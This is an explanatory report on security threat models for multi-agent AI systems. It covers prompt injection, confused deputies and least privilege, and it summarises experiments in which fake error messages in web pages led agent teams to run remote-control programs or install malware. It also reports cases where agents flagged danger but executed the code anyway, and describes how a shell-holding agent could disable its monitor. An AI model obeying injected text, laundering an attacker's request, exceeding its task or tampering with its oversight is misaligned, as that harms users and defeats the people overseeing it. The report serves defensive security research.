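# When a Compromised AI Agent Attacks Its Own Host: The Threat Model for Multi-Agent Systems

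## Agents, tools, hosts and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next action. Developers now often run several agents together on one computer, called the host, with tools that open files, execute code and log in to services. An agent is compromised when its choices serve someone other than its user, whatever the cause. A compromised agent can damage its host without breaking into anything, because someone has already granted it the access it needs.

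### The loop and the machine underneath

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that work on a user's behalf "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop". In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. To search the mailbox, the model writes a request that names the email search tool and the words to search for. A conventional program reads the request, runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model will see next, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly. The model may then request the full messages, and finally it calls a file tool to save the summary.

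A tool is a function that an agent may call to act on the world. Common tools are a browser, a file editor, an email sender and a shell, which is a program that executes typed commands. The agent can act only through its tools, and all the information it gets about the world comes back as text.

The host may be a laptop, a virtual machine or a container (a walled-off portion of an operating system). For security purposes, it includes whatever an agent can reach from there: files, accounts, and credentials such as passwords and access keys. A container only partly limits this access. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) notes that users put their passwords, calendars, emails and logged-in web sessions inside the container because the agents need them to do their work.

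### Several agents on one task

Multi-agent systems are based on the idea that several specialists with different tools should manage a complicated job better than one generalist. In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator splits up the task and decides which agent acts next. Some systems have no orchestrator, and the agents take turns in a fixed order. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of the work. In every arrangement that Triedman and colleagues examined, each agent sees part of the history of what the others have done. Many systems also have shared memory, a store of notes that the agents read and write.

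Triedman and colleagues divide the messages in a multi-agent system into data, which is the content an agent produces (such as a summary of a page), and metadata, which is operational information such as progress reports and error messages. The orchestrator relies on metadata to choose the next step, so a false error message can redirect the whole team of agents even if nobody has tampered with the content.

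Handing over a task usually means handing over privileges for it too, and this handover of privileges is called delegation. A privilege is an action the system technically lets an agent carry out, whether or not anyone wants it to. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, describe chains of delegation that run from a primary agent through its subagents and should begin with a human's permission.

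This report uses an invented team as its running example. A developer who maintains a small software library runs four agents on one laptop: an orchestrator, a web reader, a coder and a mailer. Every morning the developer asks the orchestrator to read new bug reports on the project's public website, fix the easy ones and email colleagues a summary. The web reader opens the reports and records their contents in the team's shared notes. The coder edits the library and runs its tests in a shell. The mailer writes and sends the summary.

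### Prompt injection

Anyone on the Internet can file a bug report with this project. Suppose a stranger files one that includes an instruction to any AI system that reads it. If an agent reads the report as data but follows the instruction, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a milder example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

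In a direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker plants text where the system is likely to retrieve it, without using the system themselves. The US standards institute NIST (2025) observes that the attacker in an indirect injection is a third party and the victim is often the system's own user.

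Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sets the structure of the command beforehand, and the database treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value. David C warns against expecting a similar fix for language models, because a database engine processes commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data and which natural language lacks.

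Developers label the text they feed to a model with delimiters, role tags and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these as useful practice but not as a "hard security boundary". Role tags, the most systematic of the three, divide the stream of tokens into system instructions, user messages, the model's own reasoning, its answers, and tool output. When a web page arrives as tool output, developers intend the model to use it as information without following any instructions it contains.

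In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening. It assigned an 85% probability that the model's reasoning was reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the tags attributed the whole conversation to the user. Text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output is the case closest to a hijacked web reader. In one model, the classifier's average probability that such text came from the user fell only from 99.7% to 87.6%.

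These models seem to recognise a speaker mainly by style, which anyone can imitate. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where Ye and colleagues measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where they measured the most.

Better training might shrink that confusion. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that it cannot guarantee perfect prevention in any model that runs trusted and untrusted text through the same internal pipeline with no enforced barrier between them. Part of the proof is a guessing game. An ideal classifier looks at the internal representation of some text and guesses whether the text was trusted or untrusted, when both are equally likely. Its lowest possible error rate is

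$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 1 if the two kinds of representation never overlap and 0 if their distributions are identical. A TV of 0.98 would leave an error of 1%. At the model's input the overlap is certain, because a word like "the" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in, where the model has mixed in the context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. A sceptic could press on that point, though the measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that the assumption is realistic. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text enters the same computation that settles refusals and tool calls, and that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour across the unlimited ways of encoding one message.

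The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a model could still fall for injections very rarely. Even so, a low average error rate is little reassurance when the attacker picks the text and can keep trying. The theorem also doesn't cover models with a hard internal barrier between instructions and data, or checks outside the model that independently allow or block tool calls. *ASIDE*, a 2025 proposal, tries to build separation into the model. Its test uses 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, and inserts an unrelated instruction into either the instruction part or the data part. A model scores well if it carries out the inserted instruction only when it appears in the instruction part.

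Complete separation would make agents less useful, since part of their usefulness comes from taking direction from what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that sets out to summarise one bug report, finds that the report depends on another, and decides to cover both. An agent must also follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Whether a change of course counts as initiative or hijacking depends on who wrote the text that prompted it and how far the change goes, and current agents have little reliable information about who wrote the text they read.

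### Least privilege, mediation and the confused deputy

If nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore a stranger's instructions, it matters what the agent could do if it followed them. These possible actions, including those it can cause other agents to take, are the agent's reach, which security writers also call the blast radius.

Computer scientists worked out the main rules for limiting what a program can access half a century ago. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user works with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The paragraph stating the principle, quoted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005), justifies it mainly by the damage that accidents and errors can do, so the rule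 does not depend on there being an attacker. Under a companion rule for delegation, called attenuation, an agent can pass some or all of its privileges to another agent but cannot add to them.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions once, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. If an agent is asked to comment on bug report 745, Christodorescu and colleagues would let it open that report and write in the comment box, but deny it everything else on the site. A follow-up request to summarise the report calls for different privileges, and by then the agent has already read text written by strangers.

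Saltzer and Schroeder also called for complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object. The component that does this is called a reference monitor. The idea comes from US Air Force work on shared computers in the early 1970s, where the feared attacker was a legitimate user who had turned hostile. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, every access had to pass through it, and it had to be small enough for people to test thoroughly. A language model is far too large to test that way, so an agent's monitor has to sit outside the model. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model served as the monitor and correctly refused 99% of forbidden requests, attackers would focus on the remaining 1%.

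Even a perfect monitor can approve the wrong action. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) illustrates this with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's staff gave the compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write in a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing file. A customer asked the compiler to save debugging output and entered the billing file's name as the destination. Because the compiler had permission to write in that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

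The customer had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler did. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to specify whose authority to use for which file. Hardy favoured solving this with capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder's right to an object. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for one output file, and the compiler would write the output using only the authority of that ticket.

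An agent with tools is a deputy in Hardy's sense, and it takes requests from anyone whose text it reads. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that programmers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk and impact of confusion in a model.

### Threat models

A threat model states what a system's designers assume an attacker can do, and which dangers they will and will not try to handle. In a well-known example from 2003, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the Internet's technical standards, assumed that the attacker controlled the network but had not compromised the computers at either end. The IETF's *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model* quotes the reason, which is that protection after one of those computers has been compromised is "extraordinarily difficult", although designers can limit the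 damage.

Dantuluri and Sundi trust the machinery that issues and checks permissions, but assume that an attacker may control everything any agent's model writes. A system passes their test only if an agent under such control still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it. NIST likewise describes designing systems on the assumption that a model will produce malicious output once malicious people can reach it.

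### What the example team needs

The table lists twelve privileges on the invented developer's laptop and the agents that need each one for the morning's work.

| No. | Privilege | Agents that need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start subagents and assign them tasks | Orchestrator |
| 2 | Read the shared notes | Orchestrator, coder, mailer |
| 3 | Write to the shared notes | Orchestrator, web reader, coder |
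| 4 | Fetch public web pages | Web reader |
| 5 | Read files in the project folder | Coder |
| 6 | Change files in the project folder | Coder |
| 7 | Run commands in a shell | Coder |
| 8 | Send email from the developer's account | Mailer |
| 9 | Read the developer's mailbox | None |
| 10 | Read files outside the project folder | None |
| 11 | Use the developer's keys for code hosting and cloud services | None |
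| 12 | Change the laptop's settings or the agents' own configuration | None |

Four agents and twelve privileges make 48 possible grants, and the work requires 12 of them. The last four rows list privileges that the laptop offers but the work doesn't require. If the developer starts all four agents from a personal account and adds no further limits, the operating system treats them all as the developer, so any agent with a suitable tool can do whatever the developer could. The coder can use its shell to exercise nearly every privilege listed.

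## Who the attacker is and what it is assumed to hold

In March 2026 the American research non-profit MITRE added an entry on agents that run on a person's own machine to *ATLAS* (2026), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to the entry, *Local AI Agent*, an attacker who takes control of such an agent's behaviour gains "the same level of access as the agent". That can mean complete control of the machine, including running any code, copying data out, changing settings and securing a way back in. *ATLAS* grades this technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the grade it gives to destroying data through an agent's tools.

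The damage an attacker can do depends on the privileges of the agent they control. Controlling a web reader limited to its own work would give the attacker two of the laptop's twelve privileges, while controlling the coder would give them nearly all twelve. David C recommends estimating the damage by assuming the attacker can use the agent's tools directly, and taking the worst case. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that compromised behaviour in one component can spread to later ones, so in a team the damage may extend beyond one agent.

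### How this differs from an ordinary intrusion

An ordinary intruder has to get into a system and then gain more power over it. ATLAS lists these as separate stages, called Initial Access and Privilege Escalation. Attackers often get in with few permissions, so they then exploit software flaws or careless settings to reach an administrator's account. Defenders can watch for signs of both stages, such as a strange login or an account that suddenly has new rights.

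With a hijacked agent, the attacker can skip both stages, because the user has already started the agent, logged it in and given it permissions. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) calls this the "hijacked authorized agent" and describes it for supercomputing centres, where researchers have begun to let agents diagnose failed jobs. Suppose a researcher who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent why a job in project A failed. The agent reads text that someone has planted in the job's log, then opens project B's files. The researcher's account is allowed to open them, so the system's records show nothing unusual. The attacker has not stolen a password, bypassed a file permission or become an administrator.

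The attacker needs a foothold in something the agent reads. Li lists five: a research file such as a simulation log, the output of the job scheduler, a tool's description or results, shared storage, and another agent. Li wants every study to state which foothold it assumes, because an attack that begins with unauthorised access to files shows only that the file permissions failed.

Existing controls miss this kind of hijacking because they don't record what the user asked for. A login check confirms who the user is, file permissions define what the account may open, and usage accounting records how much computing time each account uses. Li's position paper reports no attack rates, but its argument rests only on what those controls record.

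### The threat model on the developer's laptop

For the four-agent team, the attacker is the stranger who files the hostile bug report. The stranger has no password, no software flaw to exploit and no access to the models' parameters. A prudent defender assumes that the stranger knows how the team works, including its defences, and can revise an attack after each failure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes both assumptions as standard in this literature.

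Under the threat model, once an agent has read a hostile report, the attacker who wrote it can choose what the agent does next, including its tool calls, its entries in the shared notes and its messages to other agents. *Adaptive Evaluation* therefore classes other agents' earlier outputs and anything in stored memory as untrusted. For example, a message from the orchestrator to the coder may repeat the contents of a bug report.

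The attacker's goals differ between papers. Triedman and colleagues focus on running code on the user's device and stealing data. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) adds concealment, so the user should still receive the expected answer while malware installs itself in the background. In *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026), the attacker also wants to influence agents that don't exist yet by corrupting the agent that will create them. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who keeps an agent working after the user has cancelled the task.

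The assets at risk are mostly on the host. *AGATE* (2026) measures harm by changes to files, credentials, running processes, routing information and the outside destinations that an action affects, and gives no weight to a model's statement that an action is safe. *Agent libOS* (2026) adds assets that are easier to forget, including spending budgets and the records people would need to work out what happened. For the developer, the most valuable assets are probably the cloud and code-hosting keys.

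The trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would bring down the whole defence. On the laptop, it contains the operating system and any reference monitor, but not the models' output. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, puts the model's weights in the trusted base but treats the model as an untrusted generator of code. These positions are compatible because a developer can trust that nobody has altered the weights and still distrust everything the model writes after reading a stranger's text.

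### Five sets of assumptions

Small changes in these assumptions can change whether an agent is secure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves the same agent secure against one attacker and insecure against another who can time the agent's steps. The agent answers emails for a user called Alice, who approves the exact text of each reply, and a monitor allows one message per approval. The agent also holds private data, and a hostile email tells it to send that data. The monitor blocks the attempt unless the data match the approved reply word for word. If they match, the message goes out one step early and the monitor blocks the planned reply instead. The same single reply arrives either way, so an attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages learns nothing. An attacker who can time the steps learns whether the private data match the reply.

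The five papers in the table all study teams of agents, and they start the attack at different points.

| Paper | Where the attack starts | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants | What is trusted or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triedman and colleagues | Benign agents meet a hostile web page or file | The content only, with no way to prompt the agents directly | To run code on the user's device or steal data | No agent is under the attacker's control at the start |
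| Lupinacci and colleagues | One agent deals with the user and the outside world | Some of the text in the documents the agent searches, and nothing inside the model | To install malware on the host without the user noticing | The other agents get information only through the outward-facing one |
| Cai and colleagues | One agent is already compromised | That agent's output, messages and instructions to new agents | Harmful actions on the user's side, and influence over future subagents | The host and local network are intact at the start; direct attacks on them are out of scope |
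| Dantuluri and Sundi | Any agent may be hijacked | Everything any model writes, plus network traffic and stolen credentials | To misuse or exceed delegated authority | The systems that establish identity and check permissions; cryptography |
| Tran-Truong and colleagues | Hostile text arrives in tool output, shared memory or a message between agents | Every action proposed by an agent that has read it | To leak data, widen an agent's authority or act after cancellation | The host process, the monitor and the component that turns a request into permissions |

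Triedman and colleagues study benign agents and Cai and colleagues study a compromised one, but the two papers mostly examine different moments of the same attack. The agents in Triedman and colleagues' experiments are benign in the sense that nobody has tampered with them beforehand. Once hostile content steers the team into running malicious code, the team's choices serve the attacker. Cai and colleagues skip the takeover because other researchers have studied it, and their attacker needs only to place text in a channel that an agent reads.

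Researchers disagree about how an attacker can get in. Lupinacci and colleagues let only one agent face the outside, which keeps the experiment clean because they know exactly where the hostile text entered. Assuming a single entry point would be risky in practice. In the developer's team, the coder is exposed as well as the web reader, because it reads project files and test results, and outside contributors may have written some of those files. A defence that inspected only the web reader's input would miss any hostile text in them. Tran-Truong and colleagues' three channels fit this team better.

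The papers also differ on the user's role. In one of Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, the user is the attacker. Triedman and colleagues treat the user as the victim, and Cai and colleagues assume that users mean well but can't check every intermediate step. In their example, one agent finds sources for a literature review, another filters them and a third writes the draft. The user can judge the draft but will rarely see what the second agent removed. The developer likewise reads the emailed summary each morning but probably never opens the shared notes.

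### The untrusted-model standard

Dantuluri and Sundi write, "Security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security." Their test requires a fully hijacked agent to stay within its delegated authority. The agent must also be unable to use a stolen credential from anywhere but the workload the credential belongs to, and it must leave records that trace its privileged actions back through the chain of delegation.

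They apply the test to four adversaries, and each has a counterpart on the laptop:

- The confused deputy is Hardy's compiler in a new setting. The mailer may write to the developer's colleagues, and it sends them a link that the stranger chose.
- A token thief copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. A cloud key from the laptop may work just as well on the stranger's computer.
- In privilege escalation by prompt injection, planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't require. The web reader opens the developer's mailbox.
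- A compromised subagent does more damage the more authority its parent gave it. The coder needs five of the twelve privileges in the developer's list, but if it holds all twelve, so does whoever controls it.

One attack could involve all four, but it helps to separate them because they call for different remedies. For example, removing the web reader's access to the mailbox does not stop a key from working on any computer.

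The standard is weakest against the confused deputy. When the mailer sends a harmful link to its intended recipients, it has not exceeded its authority, so the system could satisfy all three conditions while the developer's colleagues click on the link. The standard is therefore better read as a minimum. It confines the attacker to what the agent's task allows, but it does not limit how much harm the attacker can do within that task.

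Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on these principles, so they have a commercial reason to prefer a standard that ordinary agent software fails. But Tran-Truong and colleagues, who are university researchers, also assume that any agent that has read hostile text may propose any action. *AGENTCAP* (2026) assumes that the attacker may select an agent's tool calls and their arguments, and trusts a policy engine, a gateway and cryptographic keys. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) makes the strongest assumption, treating the model itself as the adversary, whether an outsider has taken it over or it was misaligned from the start. This adversary can also split a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless, which would defeat a monitor that judged each action without remembering the earlier ones.

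### A host that is intact at the start

Under Cai and colleagues' assumptions, an attack can start on an intact host and end with a damaged one. They assume that nobody has compromised the infrastructure "at the beginning of the attack", and they exclude direct attacks on the server or its operating system. But an attacker could still reach the host through an agent. The main framework they tested gives subagents a shell and access to files by default, and they list arbitrary shell commands among the possible consequences. In Triedman and colleagues' and Lupinacci and colleagues' experiments, the attacker aims to control the user's machine.

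Tran-Truong and colleagues need a stronger assumption. The attacker must be unable to bypass their monitor, change its records or compromise the process it runs in for as long as the agents are working. Suppose the developer installs such a monitor under the same personal account in which the coder has a shell. Unless something else stops it, the coder could edit the monitor's files or shut the monitor down using only the access the developer had granted, and the assumption would fail.

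The guarantee in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) excludes any policy that authorises actions capable of compromising the trusted base, including changes to the policy itself. Whoever writes the policy therefore has to notice that access to a general-purpose shell may include the power to change the policy. *AGATE* assumes that the access controls around its policy and stored state work. *Agent libOS* trusts the host's operating system and points out that some tool servers run as ordinary programs under the host's account. It also cautions that a denied request shows only that the monitor stopped that particular action. The same effect may be possible by a path that the monitor doesn't cover.

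When a team of agents has shell access, "the host is trusted" is best treated as a design requirement. Someone has to put the monitor where the agents can't reach it and check that no permitted command gives them access to it.

### Whether full compromise is too pessimistic

A developer might reasonably object that most bug reports are harmless, that models resist many attacks, and that designing a system around a fully hijacked agent makes it less convenient every day to guard against an event that may never happen. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, makes a related criticism of some earlier research, which let the attacker change the agent's surroundings at will. The paper considers this unrealistic and a poor guide to real performance. Its own attacker can use only realistic openings, such as a web page or an inbox message.

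The complaint is partly fair, but it concerns how much the attacker can write, while the untrusted-model standard concerns what the model does after reading it. A stranger who files one bug report is a realistic attacker.

How the model reacts can be treated as a matter of probability. Suppose each hostile report has a 1% chance of hijacking the web reader, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $n$ reports succeeds is

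$$1 - 0.99^{\,n}$$

which is about 63% for 100 reports and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating a failed text may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula suggests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested an email assistant that fell for fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and reached 96.7% once they adapted the attacks to it. A low measured rate may therefore reveal more about the attacks someone tried than about the agent.

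Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that better models will not remove the problem. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but an attacker could send the same email with a false claim of approval, and nothing in it would need to look like an attack. An agent that can't check such claims must either believe some false ones or refuse some true ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this argument as informal, and it is weaker when the agent can check a claim, for example by asking the head of department. But an agent can't verify everything it reads, and the attacker can pick a claim that it has no way to check.

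Assuming the worst also makes for better tests. *Parallax* (2026) proposes leaving the model out and sending harmful tool calls straight to the security boundary, as if the agent were already under hostile control. A real model's safety training makes it refuse so many requests that the tester can't tell a good boundary from a bad one. The direct test shows what would happen if that training failed, and its result doesn't depend on which model the developer uses. It doesn't show how often the training would fail. Someone deciding how much inconvenience to accept needs an estimate of that too, so measured attack rates are still useful even to people who accept the worst-case assumption.

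The objection about lost usefulness is harder to dismiss, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raise it themselves. An agent cut off from all outside content would ignore the genuine approval along with the forged one. However, a designer can assume that a model may obey anything without cutting it off. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice's agent looks up her account number, then reads an email and summarises it for her. The agent can also fetch web pages, and the email, which is hostile, tells it to fetch an address that contains the account number. Dongol's monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent opens the email. The agent can still try to obey, but it can't send the number out, and Alice still gets her summary because writing it doesn't require fetching a page.

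She would lose something if the task were to reply to the email, since the agent would then need to send a message after reading a stranger's words. Dongol warns that a security proof won't reveal this loss, because a monitor that blocked every action could also be proved secure. How much usefulness a pessimistic assumption sacrifices depends on whether the task requires dangerous tools after the agent has read untrusted text. The web reader never needs a shell. The coder loses a lot, because it has to run the project's tests after reading the bug reports.

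## How one agent is taken over and gets another to run code

On the developer's laptop, the web reader processes text written by strangers, and the coder can run shell commands. A stranger can reach the coder directly only by planting text in the project files it opens. But the team's purpose is to pass information from agents that read to agents that act, so a hostile bug report can also reach the coder through the web reader.

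### From a bug report to the shell

Suppose the web reader opens a hostile report whose text imitates an error message. According to the message, a technical problem prevents anyone from reading the report, and the implied fix requires an agent with a shell. The web reader may pass this on, since reporting problems is part of its job. The orchestrator now has a stalled subtask and a plausible fix, which it assigns to the coder.

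These words can change the orchestrator's plan because they arrive as a status message. If they arrived as data, such as in a summary of the report, the orchestrator might pass them to the mailer and continue as planned. It can't easily check the message because it delegated the reading, and its only information about the page comes from the web reader.

A developer could make the orchestrator ignore error reports, but then one real failure would stop the morning's work. Triedman and colleagues trace the weakness to the same adaptivity that makes these teams useful. They call the attack control-flow hijacking, where the control flow is the order in which agents act. They formally define a run as a sequence of actions in which each action's output influences which agent acts next. A hostile document hijacks the run if, after an agent processes it, the remaining actions are the ones the attacker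 specified. Under this definition, a run could be hijacked even if every agent does its own job reasonably well.

The request also becomes more believable as it passes between agents. It reaches the coder as an assignment from the orchestrator, like all of the coder's work, and may no longer mention a bug report. Triedman and colleagues describe subagents as "laundering the adversary's requests". Hardy's compiler received the name of the billing file directly from the customer, whereas the coder receives nothing directly from the attacker.

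*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) observes that subagents in these hierarchies trust the orchestrator and carry out its instructions without verifying them independently. An attacker who compromises a low-privilege subagent can use its accepted place in the team to send instructions up to the orchestrator or across to other agents. The survey compares three studies of attacks that spread between agents. In all three, the compromised agent relayed the attack through its normal messages, so the attacker didn't need access to the channels the agents use to communicate. In one study, a single manipulated image given to one agent spread to more than a million others. That attack was a jailbreak, which makes a model disregard its safety training, so it is evidence about how far hostile content can spread, not about running code.

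Ordinary networked software is less exposed to this. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that such systems "rarely interpret arbitrary peer text as new policy". A payroll server, for example, doesn't change its rules because another server sends it a persuasive message. The paper also describes how a compromised agent can write under a trusted agent's name if messages identify their sender only through a field that the sender fills in. This can mislead people too, because some chat interfaces show users the messages agents send one another. A forged note saying that a security check has approved a command may look like a careful second opinion.

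### The control-flow hijacking experiments

Triedman and colleagues tested the attack in 2025 on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, changing the default settings as little as possible. They ran AutoGen with three methods of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One is an orchestrator that keeps a ledger of the task's progress, Selector is a similar orchestrator without the ledger, and Round-Robin has the agents act in a fixed order. They also tested CrewAI's default orchestrator and MetaGPT's Data Interpreter, for a total of five set-ups. They ran the set-ups on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and on the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, except that CrewAI worked only with the OpenAI models.

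In the main test, a user asked the agents to look at a web page, which led them to download and open a second, hostile file. The attack succeeded if the agents then tried to run a program that would give an outsider remote control of the machine. The researchers varied the style of the false error and the wording of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of set-up and model. They modified the agent that runs code so that it recorded a success and stopped before running the hostile program. They also set up their own server to listen for connections in case a program ran anyway.

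| Set-up | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection | Direct request by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
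| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

Two versions of the paper report different ranges for this experiment. The abstract of one gives 58 to 90%, which is the range for GPT-4o alone across the five set-ups. The introduction of the other gives 45 to 64%, described as an average across models.

The second range seems to contain an error. For the three AutoGen set-ups, the paper prints web averages of 58%, 64% and 58%, but the model-by-model rates in the table above average 67%, 70% and 77%. These averages were almost certainly swapped with those for a different test, in which the hostile content was in a file on the user's own device, because each printed set matches the other test's results. When recalculated from the individual rates, the web averages range from about 49% for MetaGPT to 77% for Round-Robin. The GPT-4o range doesn't depend on these averages, so it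 is safer to quote, provided the model is named.

The last two columns of the table give the most important comparison for the threat model. Triedman and colleagues tried three older templates for indirect prompt injection, and almost none of the attempts worked. They also had the user ask directly for the malicious action. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and carried out none, with the rest ending in errors or some other action. Teams built on the same model ran the hostile program in 58 to 90% of the web attacks. A developer who had tested GPT-4o alone with plainly harmful requests would have learned almost nothing about how a team built on it would behave.

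The contrast is smaller for the Gemini models. They never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40% of the time, so their results in the main test are weaker evidence of laundering.

The near-zero rate for ordinary injection comes from three stock templates used in earlier research, while the researchers designed the new attack for teams of this kind. An injection tailored to a single agent might have succeeded much more than 1% of the time. Control-flow hijacking is also a form of prompt injection. The comparison supports the conclusion that resistance to familiar injections did not protect these teams from an attack on their status messages.

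Success also depended heavily on how the content arrived. When one web page carried both the false error and the hostile program, average success across the AutoGen set-ups was only 19 to 22%. A screenshot of the page used in the main test, with no readable text behind it, worked 27 to 36% of the time. The researchers also recorded a video in which they read the attack aloud, and the agent team that transcribed it occasionally ran the program. MetaGPT was the most vulnerable set-up to the web attack with GPT-4o, but the local-file version worked in only 8% of its runs with that model and in none with the others.

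Another test on CrewAI tried to steal the user's personal information. With GPT-4o in every role, this succeeded in 27% of web attempts, compared with 62% for running the hostile program. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the number of steps involved. Replacing GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as orchestrator reduced web data theft from 27% to 18% when the subagents used GPT-4o, and from 18% to 3% when they used GPT-4o-mini. The weaker orchestrator was presumably worse at completing long tasks, including the attacker's. If that explanation is right, some of the improvement in agents' abilities since 2025 will have helped attackers, unless agents also became better at resisting attacks.

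### Refusals that did not stop the team

In several of these runs, an agent recognised the danger but the attack still succeeded. Triedman and colleagues describe these runs as individual cases and don't say how common they were.

In one CrewAI run, the orchestrator reasoned that executing a file might be unsafe and decided to find a safe way to read it. It practised on a harmless dummy file, noticed that this wasn't the file the user wanted, then went back to the hostile file and executed it. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a malicious program itself, with a note that it was a dangerous example nobody should run, and the code-executing agent ran it.

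In other CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code. It then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the program. The orchestrator had relied on the status message, which omitted the warnings in the data.

One agent's refusal doesn't stop the other agents. An orchestrator trying to finish a task may treat the refusal like any other failed attempt and try another agent or method. A developer who wants one agent's refusal to stop the whole team has to build that rule into the software that runs the team.

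A team can run a hostile file even when its assignment doesn't involve that file. One AutoGen team finished describing a harmless file, then explored the rest of the folder without being asked. It found files that the researchers had prepared for other tests and executed one of them.

### Requests from a peer agent

Lupinacci and colleagues measured how models respond when the request comes from another agent. They tested 18 models available in July 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 4 Opus, and open models such as Llama 4, in three situations. In the first, the user gave a hostile prompt to an agent with a terminal. In the second, a well-meaning user asked an ordinary question, and the agent found hostile instructions hidden in a document in the collection it searched. In the third, one agent answered the user's questions and read the poisoned document, while a second agent had the terminal.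 Each time, the attacker tried to install malware on the virtual machine where the agents ran with an ordinary user's permissions.

As of May 2026, the paper reports that direct injection worked on 17 of the 18 models, poisoned documents on 15, and requests from a peer agent on all 18. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted the poisoned document, and Llama 4 also resisted the direct prompt, but all three carried out the peer agent's request. When the poisoned documents and peer requests worked, users still received correct answers, so nothing in the reply would have made them suspicious. In the direct test, five models identified the request as malicious but still carried it out.

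These percentages are shares of models, not of attempts. The researchers tried six versions of each attack, with up to three runs of each, and classed a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. This standard favors the attacker. A model with an independent 10% chance of obeying each attempt would have an 85% chance of obeying at least once in 18 attempts, and it would then be classed the same as a model that obeyed every time.

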